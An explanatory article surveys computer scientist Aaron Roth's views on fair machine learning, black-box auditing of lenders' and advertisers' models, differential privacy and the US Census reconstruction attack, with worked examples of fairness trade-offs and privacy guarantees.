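# Aaron Roth's public views on AI, regulation and responsible machine learning

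## Who is Aaron Roth, and what does he think science can and cannot settle?

Aaron Roth is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on data privacy and on the fairness of automated decisions. In both fields he does roughly the same thing: he proposes a mathematical definition of the value at stake, looks for algorithms that provably meet it, and works out what meeting it costs. On his homepage Roth gives his post as Henry Salvatori Professor of Computer and Cognitive Science, with a second appointment in statistics and data science at Penn's Wharton School. The CV that Roth last updated in March 2025 puts his doctorate, at Carnegie Mellon, in 2010 and his arrival on the Penn faculty in 2011. With Cynthia Dwork he wrote a 2014 textbook on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. General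 readers are more likely to know *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), which he wrote with Michael Kearns, a colleague in the same department. (People sometimes confuse him with Aaron M. Roth, a researcher in Maryland, and at least one podcast page mixes up their biographies.)

He has also worked for some of the companies he talks about. He consulted for Apple and Facebook, among others, between 2016 and 2020. In July 2020 he joined Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, as an Amazon Scholar, a side role for academics. His homepage now lists that role as past and his current one as research scientist at Resolution. A nonprofit of the same name will spend a $160M grant on alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to the interests or intentions of the people it serves, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. His newest papers fit that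 move. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), for example, applies his older concern with how well a model treats each group to the training of language models on human preferences.

Roth's public statements include op-eds, a policy paper for the Brookings Institution and an accompanying event, interviews, podcasts and a court brief. Kearns co-wrote or appeared with him in many of them. The two rarely disagree outright, but they stress different things, so it matters which of them said what.

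### Harm without a culprit

Roth spoke in January 2020 at an event held by Brookings, a Washington think tank, and moderated by the sociologist Nicol Turner Lee. In Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), a transcript of the event, he said that most of the discrimination and privacy violations in the news were "the unintentional side effects of the standard machine learning pipeline", not the work of a "malicious software engineer hiding behind a curtain". He thought malice would be easier to deal with, since regulators already know how to handle malfeasance.

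In the pipeline he had in mind, a developer picks an objective function, a single number to maximize or minimize that usually stands in for accuracy or profit. A program then searches an enormous space of possible models for the one that scores best on past data. The developer can be fairly confident about the score but very little else about the model.

*Ethical Algorithm Design*, Kearns and Roth's short 2020 summary of their book, points out that a minority contributes less to average error simply because it has fewer members. If no single model can fit two groups well, a search for the lowest average error will settle on one that fits the larger group. Roth gave a geographic example in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Self-driving cars will probably gather more training data in populous areas than on rural roads, so they could reduce the total number of accidents and still do worse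 than human drivers in some places.

The other route is through the data. Roth told the same interviewer about a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that was trained on past decisions by the company's hiring managers. It marked down résumés containing the word "women" or the names of certain women's colleges. Nobody had asked for that, and the company found the problem before deploying the tool. The pattern was in the old decisions, and nothing in the training procedure would have removed it.

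A few months before the Brookings event, Roth compared algorithms to a hammer. If he hit someone with a hammer, he told Shaw in *The Human Driver*, a 2019 article for Penn, "The ethical lapse would be my own." The comparison breaks down because someone is holding the hammer when it does harm, whereas the engineers who design an algorithm are, as Roth put it, "several degrees removed" from what it ends up doing. Scolding the algorithm makes little sense and scolding the engineer doesn't help much, so the remaining option is to design the algorithm better.

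Kearns and Roth write that the "vast majority" of documented cases of bias do not seem to involve ill intent, but they give no count, and intent is hard to infer from an error rate. Their argument doesn't really depend on a count, because it only requires that ordinary training can produce discrimination when nobody wants it, and the arithmetic about minority groups is enough to show that.

At Brookings, Vikram Surya Chiruvolu, a computer scientist and psychotherapist in the audience, raised a more serious difficulty. He asked whether anything would change while the workforce had no binding ethical code. Roth doubted that signing a piece of paper would help, because the effects of a small software update can be so hard to foresee. Chiruvolu granted this, but said that even once everyone knows that automated mortgage decisions discriminate, an engineer can carry on regardless, while a therapist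 who ignored a finding like that could lose the right to practise. Kearns replied that these were corporate problems and that the pressure had to come from above, through law. He may well be right about the remedy, but his answer also concedes something, because a harm that begins as a "side effect" is no longer well described that way when a company has known about it for a year.

### Writing fairness into the objective

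If a search delivers only what its objective contains, anyone who wants fairness has to include it in the objective. Roth thinks the first step is to decide what fairness means, because "it's not enough to talk about it in English". An invented lender illustrates the method. The general method is Roth's, and Kearns used lending as an example at Brookings, but without the numbers used here.

Suppose 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would repay a loan. The lender first decides which mistake is harmful. A lending model can approve people who will default or reject people who would have repaid, and the second mistake is the one that hurts the applicant. The lender then needs a definition precise enough for a computer. The usual one is the false rejection rate, the share of people who would have repaid whom the model rejects. Suppose ordinary training produces a model that wrongly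 rejects 10% of the creditworthy applicants in group A (100 people) and 25% of those in group B (50 people), for a total of 150.

Training might stop there because one percentage point of error is ten people in group A and two in group B. A search that counts only total mistakes will therefore allow almost five extra points of error in B to remove one point in A.

Now the lender adds a fairness constraint, a condition on the training itself. In symbols, where *h* is a candidate model and FR its false rejection rate in a group:

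minimise error(*h*) subject to |FR_A(*h*) − FR_B(*h*)| ≤ γ

The number γ (gamma), which Kearns calls a knob, is the largest gap the lender will tolerate. The last step is to vary γ, retrain the model and record the cost each time. For simplicity, this description assumes that the number of defaults never changes.

| Largest gap allowed | Wrongly rejected in A | Wrongly rejected in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
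| No limit | 100 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 150 |
| 5 points | 130 (13%) | 36 (18%) | 166 |
| 0 points | 150 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 180 |

The right-hand column shows the trade-off, the measurable loss in one goal that comes with more of another. Narrowing the gap to five points spares 14 people in group B from mistakes but adds 30 in group A, about two for each person spared. Closing it completely spares six more people but adds another 20, more than three for each person spared. Someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes will choose the top row. Someone who thinks one group shouldn't bear a much larger share of the mistakes will move down the table, and has to decide how far.

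The error term has to stay in the formula because without it the lender could meet the constraint perfectly by lending to everybody or to nobody.

Kearns told the Brookings audience that this is a small change to what data scientists already do. They routinely solve optimisation problems, and the constrained version is harder but well within their training. He was more concerned about whether companies would be willing to do it. If Google made sure that race did not affect who sees advertisements for well-paid technical jobs, it would predict clicks a little less accurately, and it earns its money from clicks.

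The constraint applies to what the model does, not to its inputs. US consumer lending law instead forbids using race as an input. Kearns thinks this fails, partly because so much other data reveals race (a zip code alone is a rather accurate guide). He and Roth add in their summary that hiding group membership can widen the error gap, since one model then has to fit two populations that may behave differently. For example, the same gap in employment history might mean different things in groups A and B, and a model that can't tell the groups apart has to average the two.

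Definitions of this kind compare group averages, so they don't protect every individual. The constrained model still refuses loans to 36 creditworthy people in group B. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *The Science of Designing Ethical Algorithms* (2024), Kearns said the consolation for people in this position is knowing that the model turns down creditworthy people in other groups at a similar rate. He expected most people to find such definitions necessary but not sufficient. Stronger guarantees for individuals exist in theory, but he and Roth say these still face various barriers to realistic use.

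### When two definitions collide

Some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible, which makes choosing one harder. Roth usually illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people in Broward County, Florida, who had not gone on to reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people high-risk far more often than white people. The company behind the tool replied that it was fair because a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. As Roth told Knowledge at Wharton, academics then proved that no tool could satisfy both notions of fairness at once.

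A small invented example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 75% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 300 people correctly and 100 wrongly in the first group, and 120 correctly and 40 wrongly in the second. This means it wrongly flags 20% of the 500 people in the first group who would not reoffend, but only 5% of the 800 in the second. Equalizing those error rates requires giving up one of the two equalities, so that a flag is less reliable in one group or the tool catches a smaller share of its reoffenders. In general, the conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes.

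Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could therefore be right about their numbers. Roth adds that the conflict exists whether or not the data are biased, so "even if you somehow solve the data collection problem, you're not done". This is mathematically correct, but in practice the result applies to recorded rates, and criminal justice records are mostly of arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily, part of the difference between 500 and 200 may come from policing, and better data would reduce the conflict without removing it.

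Roth was cautious about what to do in the meantime. He told the same interviewer that differential privacy had needed about 15 years to get from a definition to a usable technology, and that work on fairness was much newer. He said nobody yet understood the consequences of imposing measures that contradict one another, and he "would be skeptical of attempts to rush in". This caution is a little at odds with the title of the op-ed he and Kearns wrote for *Scientific American* in November 2019, "Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help".

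### Who decides

Somebody still has to pick a row of the table, and Roth has said consistently that it shouldn't be the computer scientist, at least not in their role as a scientist. At Brookings he mentioned the US Census Bureau, where a committee would soon have to set the strength of its privacy protection by looking at plots of privacy against accuracy. He expected fairness to reach the same stage in perhaps 20 years. He said "the science is not going to have an answer" to how people should make such decisions. His field could at most make the trade-offs visible, so that the people with a stake could decide "with their eyes open". Four years later he told Penn Engineering that balancing the legitimate goals of different stakeholders "is not something that has a technical solution" but is politics, which people fight about. He added that, because of generative models, even the earlier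 step of saying precisely what a model is for had become harder than it was when he and Kearns wrote the book.

Kearns also says that people must choose the definitions of fairness and privacy, which he considers harder in some ways than the science. And some problems lie outside the algorithm. If the police are biased in whom they stop, or judges in how they sentence, "there's no algorithm to fix that". He described a chain from the world to data, from data to a model, and from the model's decisions back to the world. He and Roth work mostly on the middle of that chain.

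This position is modest and mostly convincing, but scientists decide more than it suggests. Whoever draws up the table has already chosen which groups to include and which kind of mistake to count. The lending table also doesn't show why group B might look riskier. Kearns knows this, and told Knowledge at Wharton that the hard questions, which he placed outside science, include whether one is protecting a group for some present reason or to redress a past wrong.

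Turner Lee raised the same point in her objection at Brookings. She said that talk of trade-offs made people like her nervous. Scientists on other panels had told her that an automated decision was an improvement if it was one percent more accurate. But a criminal justice algorithm could be one percent more accurate and still send too many African Americans to prison, she argued, because the system had put them in the database at a disadvantage before anyone trained a model. Negotiating between accuracy and fairness from that starting point means accepting the existing disadvantage.

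Kearns agreed that replacing a racist loan officer with a program doesn't remove the racism. He added that a poor neighbourhood may be a bad lending risk because banks have refused it loans for years, and that a lender that started lending there might gain a whole new community of good customers. Methods could in principle take this feedback into account, he said, but very little work had done so.

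Roth conceded, "Maybe people like us talk about tradeoffs sometimes a bit more than we should." He said that fairness and accuracy inevitably conflict only in an idealised world where the data are perfect and the objective is what one really wants, and that real cases are far from that. His example was a UnitedHealth product for choosing which patients should get extra medical help, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had examined in *Science* in 2019. The product was meant to predict health, but its makers had no data on health outcomes, so they trained it to predict future medical costs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally ill white patients, and the model therefore rated them as less in need. Training on actual health would make such a model both more accurate and fairer.

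Kearns objected that the improvement in Roth's example would not be free. The company used cost data because that was what it had. The right data were not "sitting on a different server", and collecting them would take money, which Kearns thought the company should spend. Roth's example therefore still involves a trade-off between the company's budget and both accuracy and fairness.

Roth's reply is strongest for medicine, his own example, because doctors can measure illness. It applies less well to Turner Lee's own case. Nobody has a reliable record of who committed crimes, only of whom the police arrested, so there may be no better data to collect. Lending falls somewhere in between. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so the false rejection rate, which is central to the method, depends on applicants whose repayment nobody observed. Roth co-wrote a 2019 paper on fair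 classification with this kind of partial feedback. To get the missing data, a bank has to lend to some of the people its model would refuse and see whether they repay.

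## How does he want algorithms to be regulated and audited?

Roth wants regulators to test companies' models directly, confidentially and continually, instead of waiting for a journalist to find something wrong. He and Kearns proposed this in Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, the policy paper behind their January 2020 event. Two months before the event, in Scientific American's *Socially Aware Algorithms Are Ready to Help* (17 November 2019), they had given what looks like the opposite advice, telling companies to improve their algorithms now, "without waiting for regulation to catch up".

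### Do the two texts conflict?

Kearns and Roth wrote the op-ed mainly for companies. They argue that a bank whose model turns out to discriminate can keep using automation if it retrains the model with a fairness constraint or pays to collect more data on the minority group. They think companies mostly lack the will to make these fixes. They advise policymakers to study the science.

By January the emphasis had moved to regulation. Both Penn's notice of the event, *At Brookings, the Authors of 'The Ethical Algorithm' Call for Greater Regulation* (Lopez, 2020), and Broadband Breakfast's *Government Needs to Step Up and Regulate AI Algorithms* (2020) presented the two as advocates of regulation.

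They come closest to contradicting themselves on online advertising. In the op-ed, they write that nobody can expect "armies of regulators" to check for discriminatory ads in real time, but in the Brookings paper, they want regulators to measure racial bias in Facebook's housing ads "on a sustained basis". The two positions are compatible because the op-ed is about checks done by people, while the paper proposes programs that the regulator would run.

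Both texts are consistent with what Roth told Shaw in 2019, that regulation and law have "an important role to play" but are "woefully insufficient" by themselves. An audit can show that a model discriminates, but somebody still has to train a better one. Roth and Kearns write that without methods for doing so, auditing becomes whack-a-mole.

So the two texts are compatible as advice but harder to reconcile on motives. The op-ed relies on companies choosing to act, and at the Brookings event Roth gave a reason why they might not. He and Kearns had met New York officials who were looking into complaints about Apple's credit card. According to Roth, the officials said that many lenders have the data to check whether they give women lower credit limits than men, but don't want to look because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the results.

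This account is second-hand, and Roth named no lender. But the incentive is plausible, because a lender that runs the test and finds a gap has produced evidence against itself. Roth blamed vague rules that don't set numerical requirements for lenders. Kearns wanted the law to force companies to look, report what they find and let others audit it. If the officials were right, lawyers would probably advise companies against the voluntary steps proposed in the op-ed.

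### Testing a model from outside

In the paper, Kearns and Roth complain that technology regulation comes too late. Their example is the $5 billion fine that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had recently imposed on Facebook for breaking a 2011 privacy agreement. Reporters at *The New York Times* and *The Observer*, not the FTC, discovered the violation. The settlement created committees and procedures but almost no technical means of checking whether anything had changed.

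They propose a black-box audit, a test of an algorithm through its inputs and outputs alone, without its code. It would go roughly like this:

1. The regulator decides which harm to look for and which groups to compare.
2. The company gives the regulator, and nobody else, an automated connection to the model, for permitted legal purposes only.
3. A program on the regulator's side sends carefully designed queries, such as credit applications or searches, and records the responses.
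4. The regulator averages the responses within each group and compares the averages.
5. It keeps repeating the test, so that it notices when an update changes the result.

Kearns and Roth point out that comparing error rates takes only "a small number of averages". The averages do have to come from enough cases. Imagine that a regulator has 1,000 creditworthy applicants from each of two groups, and that the model rejects 10% of one and 13% of the other. The standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance, is

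√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1000 + 0.13 × 0.87 / 1000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The gap of three points is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, and if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time. With only 100 applicants per group, the same gap is about 0.7 standard errors, and chance would produce it about half the time. The regulator would have learned almost nothing.

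Small samples are a worry here because Kearns and Roth want to protect combined subgroups as well as broad ones. They give the example of requiring that a lender's false rejection rate for disabled Hispanic women over 55 be no higher than the rate for everyone. They go this far because a model can look fair on each characteristic separately while treating a combined subgroup unfairly. If creditworthy applicants were split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a model could wrongly reject 20% of Black men and 20% of white women but no one from the other two groups. The rate would then be 10% for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, so an audit that looked at sex and race one at a time would find no disparity. Kearns and Roth call this problem fairness gerrymandering, and had worked on it in a 2018 paper with Seth Neel and Steven Wu.

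But a lender may have only a few dozen applicants in such a subgroup. There are also many subgroups to check, since two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and disability status make 60 combinations. If a regulator flags every gap that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, it should expect about three false alarms from a perfectly fair model. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires even more data.

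### Secrets, shared blame and missing staff

Kearns and Roth answer three objections in the paper. Companies will protest that access to their models exposes trade secrets and helps people game the system. Kearns and Roth agree, so they would give access only to regulators. They cite finance as a precedent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, see individual trades with their prices, volumes and counterparties, which is enough to work out the strategies of very secretive hedge funds. These regulators use the data to catch insider trading and spoofing (misleading other traders by placing orders one plans to cancel), but they may not use it to start a competing fund.

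This is a good precedent for confidentiality but a weaker one for the audit itself. Records of rejected loan applications, unlike records of trades, lack information the regulator needs, as explained below.

Another objection is that the harm may come from several firms at once. A study found that Google showed advertisements for technical jobs to men more often than to women, partly because advertisers pay more for women's clicks. Nobody could blame this mainly on Google's algorithm. Kearns and Roth reply that a regulator should measure the bias anyway, because discovering it is the first step even when there is no simple fix.

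Kearns and Roth have the least to say about staff. They concede that few people at the agencies have training in computer science or AI, and that regulators would need to design experiments as carefully as the companies do. They answer that there is "no viable alternative" to changing who works there, which argues for the change but doesn't make it any more likely. At Brookings, Turner Lee added that few people of colour get technical degrees, so hiring more quantitative staff could leave both the designers and the regulators of these systems looking unlike the people subject to them.

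Roth said he and Kearns had no particular expertise in how to create agencies that could do this work, or in how hard it would be. He hoped for long-term collaboration between legal scholars, regulators and computer scientists, but didn't think they had a "silver bullet".

### What access to the model doesn't show

Kearns wants the law to specify a model's outputs instead of restricting its inputs. He argues that leaving race out of a lending model doesn't make it fair, because zip codes still reveal race. At Brookings he added that removing names from a data set fails to make it anonymous for the same reason, since the remaining details still reveal who people are.

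A rule about outputs makes more sense than a rule about inputs, but it is harder to check. To calculate a false rejection rate, an auditor has to know which applicants would have repaid and which group each belongs to. The proposal leaves open how the auditor would get this information.

Repayment is the harder one, because neither the bank nor a regulator with complete access to the model can know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 650 of those 700 repay. If none of the other 300 would have repaid, the false rejection rate is zero. If all of them would have, it is 300 out of 950, or 32%. Querying the model more doesn't narrow that range. Unless the lender tests its decisions by lending to some applicants it would otherwise reject, the regulator has to use another measure, such as whether people with similar credit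 records get similar answers.

Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally bar US lenders from asking applicants about race, so a lender often has no record of it to give an auditor. The auditor can guess race from surnames and addresses. The correlations Kearns complains about are useful here, because a zip code that lets a model infer race also lets an auditor infer it. But wrong guesses make real gaps look smaller. If the auditor puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong one, the gap between 10% and 13% in the earlier example shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, and from 2.1 standard errors to about 1.3. The auditor would then need nearly three times as many applicants to be equally sure of the gap.

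### The Apple Card

Kearns and Roth used Apple's credit card as an example of a question a black-box audit could settle. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar difference. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives the outcome.

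The department obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Its analysts used regression, a standard statistical technique, to compare applicants with similar credit characteristics and check whether sex still made a difference. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. Spouses who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores, for instance because only one of them was on the mortgage. The department did criticize the companies' customer service and transparency. Lenders had to explain why they refused an applicant, but not why they set a low credit limit.

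This supports Kearns and Roth on the value of measuring. The anecdotes were striking and came from well-informed people, but the averages did not support them. However, the department, a bank supervisor that already examines lenders for discrimination, worked from records of real decisions and did not need black-box access. It was also slow by the standard of the Brookings paper, publishing its report 16 months after the first complaint.

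The analysts also compared only people with similar credit records, so they did not measure how many women the bank wrongly rejected. The department itself warned that credit records reflect a long history of discrimination, so a lender can perpetuate the inequality even if it obeys the law and treats people with equal records equally.

Two of its findings complicate what Roth and Kearns said in 2020. Goldman Sachs had a programme to ensure that its model would not produce unequal results of this kind, so at least one lender had been willing to look. The law that the department applied also covered outcomes as well as inputs, because it recognised disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral has unequal results for a protected group. Kearns's criticism of the ban on using race in a model is fair, but that ban was only part of lending law.

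### Wrong data and well-meaning engineers

An audit of average error rates does little for someone whose own file contains a mistake, because a model can pass if errors are equally common in every group. Judith Hellerstein, an audience member at Brookings, asked how people could get hold of their data and correct it. Roth replied that an applicant for credit may get a decision in under a minute without learning whether the lender looked at a credit score or at social media, let alone whether the information was right. He wanted people to have the right to see and correct the data used in such decisions, as they already can with credit reporting agencies.

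Kearns agreed, and said it would take law and policy, not technology. He expected friction, because much of the saving from automated decisions comes from not deliberating over each one. The existing right to dispute errors in credit reports doesn't guarantee that the reports are accurate. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a 2013 FTC finding that, decades after Americans gained that right, 5% of consumers had errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

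Roth had less hope for Chiruvolu's idea of an ethics pledge for engineers. He gave the example of Facebook's newsfeed, where engineers making small updates could not easily have predicted that these would lead to filter bubbles, so a promise to behave ethically would not have stopped them. Kearns, who teaches a course on ethical algorithms, saw no harm in a pledge but thought legal pressure on companies should come first.

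### The case for a lighter touch

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a rather different view in May 2018, before either of the joint texts. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro oppose a single regulatory framework for all algorithms, an independent commission to run such a framework, and any requirement that companies explain their algorithms to the public. They think all of these would reduce the use of AI and its benefits. They would regulate only where there is a specific harm, through the agency that already oversees the sector. They say operators should be able to verify that a system does what they intend, and to identify and correct harmful results.

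Some of this is compatible with what Kearns and Roth want. They also oppose opening up algorithms to everyone, they allow for "existing or new" agencies, and their best precedent comes from regulators of a single sector. The Apple Card investigation is a point in favour of New and Castro, since an existing regulator used powers it already had.

The disagreement is about incentives. New and Castro say that developers and users of algorithms have strong reasons to remove flaws such as bias, because these make the algorithms less effective. That is true of a flaw like the one in Amazon's résumé screener, which made the tool worse at finding good candidates, but not when fairness reduces accuracy or revenue, as in Kearns's example of Google's job advertisements. It is even less true if looking for bias creates legal risk. In those cases, leaving the bias alone can be in a company's interest,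 and to find it, sector regulators would need something like the access that Kearns and Roth propose.

### New York and Washington in 2025 and 2026

Later events offer some evidence about how such rules work, although the comparisons made here with the 2020 proposal are not Roth's. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must also publish a summary and notify candidates, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

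The employer therefore arranges the test, whereas Kearns and Roth want the regulator to run it. The law avoids the problem of unseen outcomes only because its test is less demanding. Comparing selection rates doesn't require knowing which rejected candidates would have been good at the job. The law also doesn't cover age or disability, so it would miss many of the combined subgroups Kearns and Roth had in mind.

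In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had also judged possible violations without consulting the city's own technology office, which had relevant expertise.

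Coverage also seems thin. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit under the law up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. That figure is not a compliance rate, because the law applies only to jobs in the city and only when the tool largely drives the decision, but employers mostly judge for themselves whether a tool does.

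The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would bring it a little closer to testing them itself. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC and has focused early on algorithmic decisions. Kearns and Roth called for this kind of change in personnel, though more staff may not mean better audits. WilmerHale and DLA Piper are also law firms writing for potential clients, so they have some reason to stress the risk of enforcement.

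The two authors had criticised the FTC for acting slowly over Facebook, and the agency is now investigating AI developers. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported the investigation on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

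A subpoena for documents about past incidents is close to the reactive approach that Kearns and Roth described in 2020, and it gives the agency no ongoing way to test a model. Their audit would not obviously have worked better here, though. It is good at finding consistent differences between group averages, but a safety incident may be a single rare event that thousands of test queries never trigger.

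## What does he say about privacy law and the US Census?

Roth starts from the premise that removing names from a set of records does not protect the people in it. He and Kearns illustrate this in *The Ethical Algorithm* with the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts in the mid-1990s. A state agency had released the hospital records of state employees without names, but with each patient's zip code, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter roll of Cambridge, where Weld lived. It listed the same three details beside each name. Six people on the roll shared Weld's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code, so the three details were enough to identify his hospital record.

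None of the three details identifies anyone by itself, so a law that lists forbidden identifiers has to anticipate every combination. The main US health privacy rule contains such a list, and it would have stopped Sweeney's match because the rule requires removing full birth dates and most of the zip code. But *Amicus Brief of Data Privacy Experts* (Calo, Canetti and colleagues, 2021), a court filing that Roth signed, cites researchers who used newspaper stories to identify patients in Maine and Vermont from records that met the rule's standard.

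### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy makes no list of identifiers. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, M the procedure that produces the published result (with some randomness in it), and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

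for every such pair, whichever of the two comes first. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value means more privacy.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease, and the true number is 100. One person can change this count by at most 1, so it is enough to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2. The hospital might publish 98 or 103, and the figure will be within 6 of the truth about 95% of the time.

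An observer might know about every patient but one, and think that patient is equally likely to have the disease or not. The observer then knows that the true count is either 99 or 100. Any number the hospital publishes is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely under one count as under the other. The observer's odds can therefore move from 1:1 to at most 1.65:1, so the observer can guess correctly at most about 62% of the time.

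The guarantee limits what the publication adds to an observer's knowledge about a person in the data, but it doesn't limit what the observer already knew. An observer who was 50% sure of something about that person could become 62% sure, and one who was already 90% sure could become 94% sure. Popular accounts are therefore wrong when they say, as they often do, that nobody can do "better than random guessing" about the person.

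These small gains accumulate. Ten counts published at ε = 0.5 each can add up to ε = 5, which raises the 62% to more than 99%. Calo and colleagues compare this to radiation exposure, where each dose may be harmless but the total isn't. An error of 6 hardly matters in a count of 100,000 but ruins a count of 8, so most of the trouble over the census has concerned small places.

The Census Bureau's 2020 system used a different noise distribution from the hospital example and a slightly weaker form of the guarantee. It also adjusted the noisy figures so that no count was negative and the totals matched the state populations, which had no noise. For the redistricting data, the Bureau chose an ε of 19.61. Taken literally, this would let an observer's odds shift by a factor of hundreds of millions. That is a worst-case limit for all the tables together, so the real leakage is probably far smaller,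 but the formal guarantee is much weaker than in the hospital example.

### Leaks and inferences

Roth distinguishes between information leaked from a dataset and inferences that anyone can draw from what people make public. In an example from his 2014 textbook with Dwork, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may then raise the premium of someone it knows to smoke. The smoker would have been just as badly off without taking part in the study. Differential privacy does not prevent this and isn't meant to, since learning such facts is the purpose of research.

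Social media makes such inferences easy. A company can train a model on data from volunteers who reveal both their sexual orientation and the pages they like, then apply it to anyone whose likes are public. In 2020 Roth said that no technical or regulatory measure could prevent such inferences.

He is right about the technical part, because the pattern would be there without any particular person's data. The regulatory part is too strong, or at least depends on what "prevent" means. A law can restrict what a company does with a guess, even if it can't stop the company from being able to make one. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, gets the same special protection as an explicit statement. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company infers from other data,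 so a shop that predicts which customers are pregnant generally needs their consent. Such laws are hard to enforce, partly because a model's output can depend on a trait that nobody has recorded. But bans on using race in lending have the same problem, and Roth's answer there was better measurement.

Roth's comments on the right to have one's data deleted are mostly in technical papers. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, including Roth, 2021) points out that people may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them, and that many methods for removing a person's influence from a model had assumed that requests don't depend on the model. The paper uses differential privacy to repair the guarantee. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, including Roth and Kearns, 2024) shows that deletion can itself expose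 someone's data. For example, if ten people earn $50,000 on average, and the average falls to $48,000 when one person's data is removed, that person earned $68,000. The paper does much the same to simple statistical models by comparing the versions before and after a deletion. Neither paper argues against the right, but both imply that a law granting it needs to specify more than deletion.

### Alabama's lawsuit

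Roth told the Brookings audience in January 2020 that a committee would soon set the census's privacy parameter. The Bureau had already decided to change its privacy method by then. In 1990, 2000 and 2010 it had used swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in nearby places. Its own researchers then tried a reconstruction attack, which uses published statistics to work out the records behind them.

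Calo and colleagues describe how researchers used a small fraction of the 2010 census tables to produce a record for each of the 308.7 million people counted. The census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity were all correct in 46% of these records, or in 71% if the age could be off by a year. The researchers then linked the records to commercial data and correctly identified 52 million people.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data, and 16 other states supported the suit, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Roth, Dwork and 18 others filed their brief in April. They called differential privacy the only known way to protect large statistical releases against reconstruction. They also asked the court to distinguish the definition of differential privacy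 from the Bureau's system, just as a required stopping distance for cars is distinct from a particular set of brakes. Errors in the Bureau's figures could then be a fault of its system's design without counting against the definition.

Steven Ruggles, an expert witness in the case, had compared the Bureau's attack with random guessing and thought it much less impressive than it sounded. The brief replies that guessing works well in large blocks but badly in small ones. In blocks of fewer than ten people, the attack got over 20% of records right, compared with 3.5% for guessing. In blocks of 10 to 49, where almost a third of Alabamians live, the figures were over 40% and 12–15%. Ruggles's guesses also had to match only age and sex, while the attack had to match race and ethnicity too. This is a good answer, and it shows that people with few neighbours are most at risk.

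Jane Bambauer, a law professor, filed an opposing brief. She thought the Bureau should protect against predictable risks, and criticised differential privacy for guarding against unrealistic attackers, such as one who knows every record except one. Calo and colleagues reply that the Bureau must keep answers confidential for 72 years, can't know what data or methods attackers will have by then, and can't take back what it has published. The point about irreversibility is strong, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up. Taken to its limit, worst-case reasoning would justify any amount of noise, and the Bureau plainly didn't take it that far when it chose a privacy-loss budget of 19.61. The signatories also had a stake in the method, which some of them had helped to invent, according to the brief they signed.

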